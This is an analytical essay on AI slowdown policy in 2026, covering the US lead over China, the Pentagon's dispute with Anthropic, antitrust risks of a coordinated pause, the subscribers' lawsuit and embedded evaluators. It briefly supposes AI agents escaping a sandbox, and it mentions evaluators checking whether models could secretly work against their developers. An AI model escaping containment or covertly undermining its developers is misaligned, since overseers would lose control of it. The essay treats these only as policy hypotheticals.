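These estimates measure somewhat different things. Epoch AI compares when Chinese and American companies released similarly capable models and finds an average gap of about seven months. ChinaTalk would add two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Amodei's range, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, may go higher because he knows what Anthropic hasn't released.

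On any of these figures, the United States would still be ahead after a six-week stop, but a year's stop would use up its whole lead. The calculation overstates the effect of a delay by Anthropic alone, however, because the country's lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. As long as OpenAI and Google continue, a six-week delay at Anthropic would reduce that lead little, if at all. The China argument is therefore a weak objection to one company's delay, but a much stronger one to a slowdown by the whole industry.

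Even if the whole American industry delayed, its lead would probably shrink by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

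The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It says distillation has erased about half that lead, leaving 6.5 months. Epoch reached a similar figure using very different methods, so seven months is probably a decent estimate of the lead for released models.

If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would gradually run out of new work to copy. At their present pace, they would reach the current American level in about seven months. It should take them at most 13 or 14 months, which is how far behind they would be without any help from American work. A one-year stop might therefore leave the United States slightly ahead or about five months behind, depending on how much Chinese labs can still learn from already public models.

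The Institute's figures also suggest that American labs could slow down and lose less of their lead than if they stopped. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to a 13-month lead, each adds a little over three months. Labs that permanently gave up half their training capacity would then lose about three months in total, rather than falling further behind every month as they would if they stopped. This calculation is rough, and it would fail if some important ability needed a very large training run.

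Developers are also trying to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI reports that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If such defences last, the lead will grow and a slowdown will erode less of it. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences also do little to hide how a model writes and tests code on a customer's computer.

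That weakness matters because Chinese developers seem to have copied most, and come closest to the Americans, in coding. Most AI research is software work, so the American lead may be smallest in the ability that could do most to speed up development of the next models. This is the best reason to doubt estimates of a more comfortable lead.

In a paper about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a large lead in computing power, thanks partly to limits on chip exports, but only a small one in the intelligence of their models. Keeping advanced chips out of China would protect the lead without requiring American developers to hurry. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills for this purpose. The last would require exporters to make sure advanced chips stay where they are supposed to be.

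The administration has been less strict. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Huang and Sacks argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. They might be right over ten years. But if a lead of a few months is important enough to rule out a safety delay, selling China the chips it lacks is hard to justify.

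### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence.

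In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy could exploit. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

In this dispute, Anthropic was trying to limit what a customer could do with a model it had already built, which had nothing to do with the pace of development. The case is still evidence of what the government can do to a developer that refuses a request.

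The $200 million contract hardly mattered financially, because it was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation was much more dangerous. Hegseth said that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of Anthropic's computing power, although the law probably doesn't allow a ban that broad. The pressure did limited damage because Anthropic's sales kept growing rapidly, but a developer short of money might have given in.

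### The ban on Anthropic's models in June

In June the government banned Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, according to The Straits Times, because officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. ABC News mentions a ban on only one model. The United States has no AI safety law that would let officials block a release, so they used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

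This time the government forced the company to delay. Trump later boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. He evidently accepts that a model can be too dangerous to sell, but he objects to letting developers or a permanent regulator decide that the whole industry should slow down.

Opponents of new laws can say that the government imposed the ban quickly without one. Supporters can point out that export controls are a poor tool for the purpose, because a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Amodei wants officials to be able to stop a training run as well as a release, under a defined procedure that prevents what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions.

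### How the administration has used its powers

Most of the pressure on developers so far has had some purpose other than preventing a slowdown.

| Means of pressure | What the administration did | Was it aimed at a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Told agencies to stop using Claude | No, at Anthropic's limits on military use |
| Security designation | Called Anthropic a supply-chain risk | No, it was part of the same dispute |
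| Export controls | Banned Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks | No, the ban itself caused a delay |
| Action against state laws | Told the Justice Department to challenge them in court | Indirectly, since such laws could slow every developer |
| Public attack | Called the warnings a hoax and a conspiracy | Yes |

The administration has mainly used words to press developers that want to slow down, and Sacks even said he supported a company's choice to wait. It is also unclear whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to train a new model, since a model that doesn't exist yet is very different from the goods the government usually orders under that law. Still, an executive who remembers what happened in February may hesitate to annoy the president, even if no official threatens the company over a delay.

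### Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described agreement on federal regulation that year as almost unimaginable. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies had a responsibility to make their models safe. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, accused Republicans of abandoning their duty to protect the public.

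Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January. Parekh reports that Democratic senators are preparing a broad AI bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But Trump can block any bill that lacks a two-thirds majority in each house, so the new Congress may do more to embarrass developers that race than to stop them.

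States have moved faster. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law. Neither state limits the speed of development. A company that can be fined for breaking its published plan has a reason to promise less in it. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with the California law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

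The administration has tried to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the White House (2026) proposed a national framework under which Congress would override state laws it considered too burdensome. Congress hasn't enacted it.

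Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The administration reasonably objects that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive, particularly for small companies. That is a better argument for a single strong federal law than for removing state laws before there is one.

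State governments can also slow AI by restricting data centres. Parekh writes that candidates who promised tougher rules for data centres won governorships in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Voters worried about electricity bills and water may therefore affect the industry's pace more than any safety law passed so far. However, a rule that moves a data centre to another state doesn't slow the industry for long.

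### Europe and Britain

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or order them to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can't order an American company to stop training in Texas, but losing European customers would make a reckless release less profitable.

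European leaders want growth too. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. That month Britain and the United States refused to sign an international declaration on AI at the Paris summit. Britain has relied mainly on voluntary tests by its AI Security Institute. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A European government that tried to slow American developers would therefore have to consider the risk to its exports and chip supply.

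## Why competition law makes a joint slowdown risky

A company can postpone its own model without government permission. If it also wants its rivals to wait, it has to deal with competition law (called antitrust law in the United States), which restricts what competitors may agree to do. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The companies may well win, but anyone planning a real joint slowdown has good reason to worry about antitrust law.

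### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Whoever brings a case must show that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. A private plaintiff must also show that the loss of competition injured them.

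The agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and the companies may never have met. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to set minimum ticket prices at competing cinemas. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the letter, but the Supreme Court ruled that knowing of the common plan and joining in was enough.

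Companies can also behave alike without agreeing to, which lawyers call parallel conduct. Three developers might each postpone a training run after the Hugging Face break-in because each fears a similar accident. That is lawful, even if each watches the others and expects them to wait. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint can't rest on parallel conduct alone and must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, such as private contacts between rivals or a decision that would have hurt a company unless its rivals did the same.

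Developers could easily fit that last description. In an assurance game, a company slows down only if it is confident that the others will too, so its choice looks like part of a common plan even if it only guessed correctly what they would do.

Once a court finds that companies made an agreement, it has two main ways to judge it. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or per se, because they almost always harm competition. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall in this category, and the companies can't defend them by showing that they did little harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. In the version the Supreme Court used in Ohio v. American Express (2018), the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can answer that the agreement also helped competition, for example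 by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, the choice between these methods is decisive for a joint slowdown. If a court sees only an agreement to restrict production, it is unlikely to uphold the agreement, even if the safety argument is compelling.

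### How slower improvement can count as a limit on output

If AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers would get less for their money, even if they could still buy as much AI as before. Someone who pays $20 a month expects the service to improve as the companies compete. If the companies agree to hold back, that person pays the same $20 for a weaker model than competition would have produced. Holland & Knight therefore warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production.

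Authorities have brought similar cases against carmakers. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce smog, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement.

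These carmakers held back technology that protected the public, so a judge might be more lenient with developers that hold back something dangerous. Still, in both cases, the pace of technical improvement counted as something companies must compete on.

### Why safety has been a weak defence

The leading case on safety is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Companies may argue that a restraint makes competition work better, but they can't defend it by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Only Congress can make an exception on that ground.

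Anthropic's argument that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone is uncomfortably similar. It is in effect a claim that competition makes AI dangerous, and even if that is true, it may not be a defence under competition law.

A group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their pay, partly on the grounds that better pay would improve the defence their clients received. Despite that motive, the Supreme Court condemned the boycott outright in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990).

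Developers would do better to argue that safety makes AI more valuable to customers. A hospital might buy an AI agent only if it trusts that the agent won't break into other systems, so an agreement that created this trust could expand the market. But the plaintiff could answer that shared tests would create the same trust without slowing anyone down. Courts have occasionally been more generous. In 1993 a federal appeals court ordered a fuller examination of an agreement between MIT and other universities on financial aid, including its benefits for poorer students. That case may help AI developers less, because universities are charities and AI developers expect to make a great deal of money.

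Antitrust experts disagree about how much cooperation the law allows. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports a panel's anonymous answers to the question. One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another wrote that the engineers' case arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all, and feared that other social goals would soon become excuses too.

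### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the September lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports their claim that the companies made the agreement largely on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs say it began with the July letter. The plaintiffs say a slower pace will make their subscriptions less valuable.

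The plaintiffs don't deny that AI may be dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it could kill everyone if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, The Indian Express reported. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The dispute is therefore about who may decide that the whole industry should slow down.

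Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases recover three times their losses, and each company in an illegal agreement can owe the full amount. Suppose 50 million American subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes their service worth 5% less for two months. The subscribers lose $2 each, or $100 million in all, so the companies owe $300 million. If the slowdown lasts a year, the companies owe $1.8 billion. Companies with that many subscribers could pay such sums, though business customers could sue for much more. A court can also order the companies to stop coordinating, which might matter more than the damages to those who want a slowdown.

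So far the court has dealt with who belongs in the case. SpaceXAI tried to split off its part and send it to a private arbitrator, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, November 16, 2026). That ruling doesn't settle whether the four companies agreed to anything.

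### Whether public statements can prove an agreement

Competitors can make an illegal agreement through public statements. In 2015 passengers sued the four largest US airlines, alleging that they had agreed to limit the number of seats they offered. The airlines' executives had publicly promised "capacity discipline". A judge let the case continue in 2016, partly because of such statements. American and Southwest later paid $60 million in total to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

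The AI plaintiffs have some similar evidence. Amodei invited his rivals to join a plan, and three endorsed it within a day. The July letter cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which suggests slowing down would hurt a company unless its rivals slowed too. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on AI safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, so the companies had opportunities to make an agreement in private.

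But the public statements don't say how much anyone would slow down, when they would start or how anyone would check. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination he wanted would need government support, which suggests he didn't think he had already arranged it. In an unrelated case about Google's search engine, a judge dismissed publishers' claim that Google had promised them visitors in return for their content. "An expectation is not an agreement," he wrote, according to Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*. The plaintiffs in the slowdown case similarly need evidence that others committed to slowing down, even if Amodei expected them to.

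The companies' later actions help their defence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models within ten weeks of the essay. OpenAI's promise to accept embedded evaluators was a more definite response to Amodei, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI can train or sell. The plaintiffs may cite Anthropic's postponement of a training run, but their own concession makes it a poor example unless they can link the delay to a rival's promise.

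The subscribers' case would become much stronger if AI developers exchanged unpublished training schedules or release plans during their safety talks. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two lawsuits over pricing software that competing hotels used. An appeals court revived the Atlantic City case in July, partly because the hotels allegedly knew that their rivals were also supplying private data. Another appeals court, whose rulings bind the judge in the AI case, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas, though the arguments in the two appeals differed.

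The subscribers will also have to prove that they lost something. Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claim that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The consumers had no evidence that better search services would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers would likewise have to identify an improvement that they would have received sooner. They sued less than a week after the alleged agreement, when they could hardly have lost much, and the autumn's rapid releases haven't made a loss easier to prove.

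The current public record is decent evidence that several executives wanted the industry to slow down, but weak evidence that they agreed to slow it down.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between developers or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver that covered only conversations would let companies discuss these limits but might not let them agree to any.

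Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work that would give people confidence in AI's safety. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver for the three companies' safety talks, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. They are probably right about technical safety work, but Amodei's request makes more sense for an agreement on speed.

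The US has two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Justice Department was already watching the developers in April, after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, told Semafor (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026) that he was open to new approaches but still had to stop unlawful collaboration.

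His successor, Stanley Woodward, said on September 17 that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was considering an update to the government's antitrust guidance on cybersecurity. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October 7, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would go much further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

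Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made the "moat-digging" remark. He meant that regulation and an exemption together could protect the leading companies from challengers. When he first said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, he called it a personal opinion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, also oppose an exemption. Kanter argued that genuine safety work doesn't need one because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

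Some senators were more sympathetic, and in September they tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wants to make developers pay for harm that their agents cause, responded to the idea on September 30 with "no, no, no" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

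A waiver would also protect the companies only partly, because the Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue but can't stop subscribers or state governments from suing. Even if both agencies had approved Amodei's plan on September 12, the four plaintiffs could have filed the same lawsuit six days later.

### Whether a slowdown would shut out newcomers

Several smaller companies think the leaders want to protect themselves from competition. The French developer Mistral said some incumbents were using the moment to strengthen their position and seek regulation that favours them. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Tom's Hardware reported that the state-owned newspaper China Daily compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before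 announcing the guest list.

By itself, a slowdown among the leaders should help newcomers. If the four largest developers stopped for six months and Mistral continued, Mistral would get closer to the frontier and might win some of their customers. Cartels often break down for this reason. The leaders would therefore want newcomers to slow down too, and the critics have a good case on this point.

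A compulsory test that cost $20 million would equal 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $100 million. Leading developers could also design a test around their own methods. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring once recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes, and they won by four votes. In Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that this was not lobbying protected from antitrust liability, even though many local governments adopted the association's code as law.

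These problems have fairly simple remedies. A standards body could give small developers and outside researchers a vote, and require expensive tests only for models with dangerous abilities. Developers could also exclude smaller rivals from any limit on training. Mistral and Cohere have their own commercial interests, since they compete with the companies they criticise. Their objection is weak if the leading developers would restrain only themselves, but strong if those developers want both an exemption for their own agreements and a large role in writing everyone else's rules.

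### Lawful ways to coordinate

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The table compares the main routes to such work.

| Route | What it protects | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decision | A company's own delay, even if rivals also wait | Nobody else |
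| Published standard | The standards body, from triple damages if it notifies the agencies | Those who vote on the standard |
| Petitioning government | Joint lobbying, even for rules that would hurt competitors | Nobody else |
| Business review letter | The described plan, from a Justice Department lawsuit while the department keeps its view | The Justice Department |
| Research venture | Joint research, from automatic condemnation, and from triple damages if the partners notify the agencies | The partners |
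| Defense Production Act agreement | Actions within an approved plan, including from private lawsuits | The companies, the president or his delegate, and the attorney general |
| New statute | Whatever Congress chooses to exempt | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house |

An independent decision to slow down is the safest option, but a company should be careful how it announces one. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a public call with analysts to invite its only major rival to end a price war. The FTC can act against such an invitation under a separate law, even if the rival never accepts. A developer that announces it will stop training on March 1 if OpenAI does too would be offering the kind of assurance that could end a race, but the FTC would have a reason to investigate.

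The laws that protect standards-setting and joint research give developers only limited cover for a joint slowdown. The standards law covers the body that writes a standard but not the companies that take part. The research law lets developers pool money and staff to study, say, how to detect a deceptive model, but it generally doesn't cover a promise to do less of their own separate research, which a joint slowdown would require.

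The freedom to petition protects developers that jointly ask Congress for a law requiring everyone to slow down, but it doesn't cover a private agreement among them to slow down without one.

A business review letter would be a good way to find out whether the Justice Department would object to a joint slowdown. Companies describe a plan, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. The process can be slow, but during the 2020 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent health proposals within seven days of getting the necessary information. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts favoured such letters over an exemption. The Justice Department published AI guidance on December 3, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes advice on companies' internal controls, which doesn't help rivals that want to coordinate.

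The Defense Production Act offers more protection without a new law. It lets the government arrange voluntary agreements between companies to deal with a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work, and officials must supervise the companies' meetings. Companies that follow the agreement in good faith have a defence in antitrust cases, including cases brought by customers or states. The government used the act in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. The act might also suit an agreement to prevent AI cyberattacks, but the administration would have to want one.

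Congress could write a safer and clearer exemption that covers only safety measures, excludes prices and wages, requires the companies to publish their agreements, and ends after two years unless Congress renews it. But American law wouldn't bind the European Commission, so companies would need separate advice before coordinating sales in Europe.

Congress could also avoid the problem by letting a public authority decide. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill, reported by Politico, that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to suspend a dangerous model. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers wouldn't need to agree on anything, but such a high threshold would do little to slow the industry before a model became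 very dangerous.

### Four ways to cooperate after an accident

Suppose agents at developer A escape from a sandbox, and A meets its rivals B and C to discuss what to do. The table sorts four possible responses by legal risk.

| Action | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a report of the incident | Low | It helps each company defend itself |
| Adopt a common escape test | Low to moderate | Each company still decides what to do with its results |
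| Agree on a capability threshold for stopping | High | It limits what each company may develop |
| Agree on a release date | Very high | It directly removes competition over timing |

A can explain how its agents escaped and how to close the gap. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. But that guidance doesn't cover A telling B and C that it will resume training on October 1 and release the model in December. Those dates are competitive information that B and C don't need for their own security.

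A shared test also carries fairly low legal risk if the companies publish the method, let other developers use it and decide separately what to do about a bad score. It could improve competition by helping customers compare models. The risk rises if the three agree that nobody may sell a model that fails, particularly if they know a smaller rival's model would fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

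Now suppose the companies agree to stop training any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks until it passes a safety review. A court might use the rule of reason because the limit applies only to dangerous models and ends once the safeguards work. But the plaintiff could point out that each company can set its own threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. If the companies replied that competition would tempt them to ignore separate thresholds, their argument would be much the same as the engineers' in 1978. The companies should get approval under the Defense Production Act or a new statute before agreeing to such a limit.

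An agreement that nobody will release a new model before March 1 would be even harder to defend. It would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones, and all three companies could keep selling their old models without worrying that a rival would release a better one. After reading A's incident report, B could still decide on its own to wait until March 1. If the three want a common waiting period, they can ask Congress to require one, as Amodei wants it to do for AI research. Every developer would then have to wait, without needing a promise from its rivals.

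## What developers, investors and governments can do next

A developer can legally slow down on its own, but its rivals can then overtake it. If it first gets them to agree to slow down too, they could all end up in court. Developers, politicians and campaigners have proposed several solutions. It helps to compare them by who would have to act, whether they would reduce what a single company loses by slowing down, whether outsiders could check them, and how they might fail.

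### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer that fears being the only one to slow down can promise to slow down if named rivals do too. In the more dangerous of the two games between companies A and B, A earned only 12 if it slowed down alone, so it had to be about 87% sure that B would also slow down. If both make conditional pledges and can quickly see whether the other is keeping its word, neither will earn only 12 for long, and A can slow down while being much less sure of B.

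Developers could easily sign a conditional pledge to slow down, and neither investors nor governments would need to act. But "we will slow down if others do" is vague. A more useful pledge would be specific. For example, Anthropic might promise not to start any training run above a stated size for three months from March 1, if an evaluator confirms that OpenAI and Google are doing the same. Without a start date, each company could wait for the others to go first and never slow down, without breaking its promise.

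A pledge's chance of taking effect also depends on how many rivals have to comply. Suppose a pledge names four rivals, and each is independently 80% likely to slow down. There is a 41% chance that all four will, but an 82% chance that at least three will. A pledge that tolerates one holdout is therefore twice as likely to take effect, though it is worth less if the holdout is the company closest behind.

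In an if-then commitment, an older kind of promise, a company agrees to add certain safeguards if its own models reach a certain ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares these commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and keeps improving. He accepts that they will be vague at first, because a mature science of AI risk could take decades. Revising commitments over time is sensible for safeguards that a company is still learning to build, but rivals can't rely on a promise that may change next month. A conditional pledge would work better if the company couldn't revise it for a fixed period, say six months.

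A public offer of this kind could also interest the FTC, so developers would be safer making it under a government-approved agreement.

Some people who want AI development to stop object to attaching any conditions to a pause. Häggström supports a position called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander recently argued against it, and thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published replies criticizing his argument. A conditional pledge does give every company an excuse to keep racing while any rival is still racing. A developer could reduce this problem by combining the two approaches, for example by waiting six weeks whatever happens and another six if its main rivals join in.

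### How far embedded evaluation has got

Someone has to confirm that each company is keeping a conditional pledge, and embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

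The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The details come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
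|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged legal information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical reasons or intellectual property |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
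| Information from conversations | Same rules as other findings | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

METR formally has more freedom than Anthropic's other evaluators. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish. But Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

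Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but the pilot still gives assessors less access than Altman promised.

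The assessors also have jobs other than measuring speed. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. To check a pledge to slow down, an evaluator would need to see training schedules and computing records, but it might only have to publish whether the company kept the pledge. Companies may accept that more easily than a detailed report because it would reveal less about their research.

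Six people can still miss a great deal. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure. METR can at least afford to grow, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It reported two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that knows several developers' secrets will attract more attacks.

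A bigger weakness is that the companies choose who evaluates them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. A law requiring AI audits could copy this by charging every large developer a fee and letting an agency choose the auditors.

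Audits are useful mainly because they let a company that slows down find out whether other developers are slowing down too. By themselves, they do little to reduce what the company loses by delaying.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

Developers that want to stop at the same point need a way to measure where they are. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

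Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

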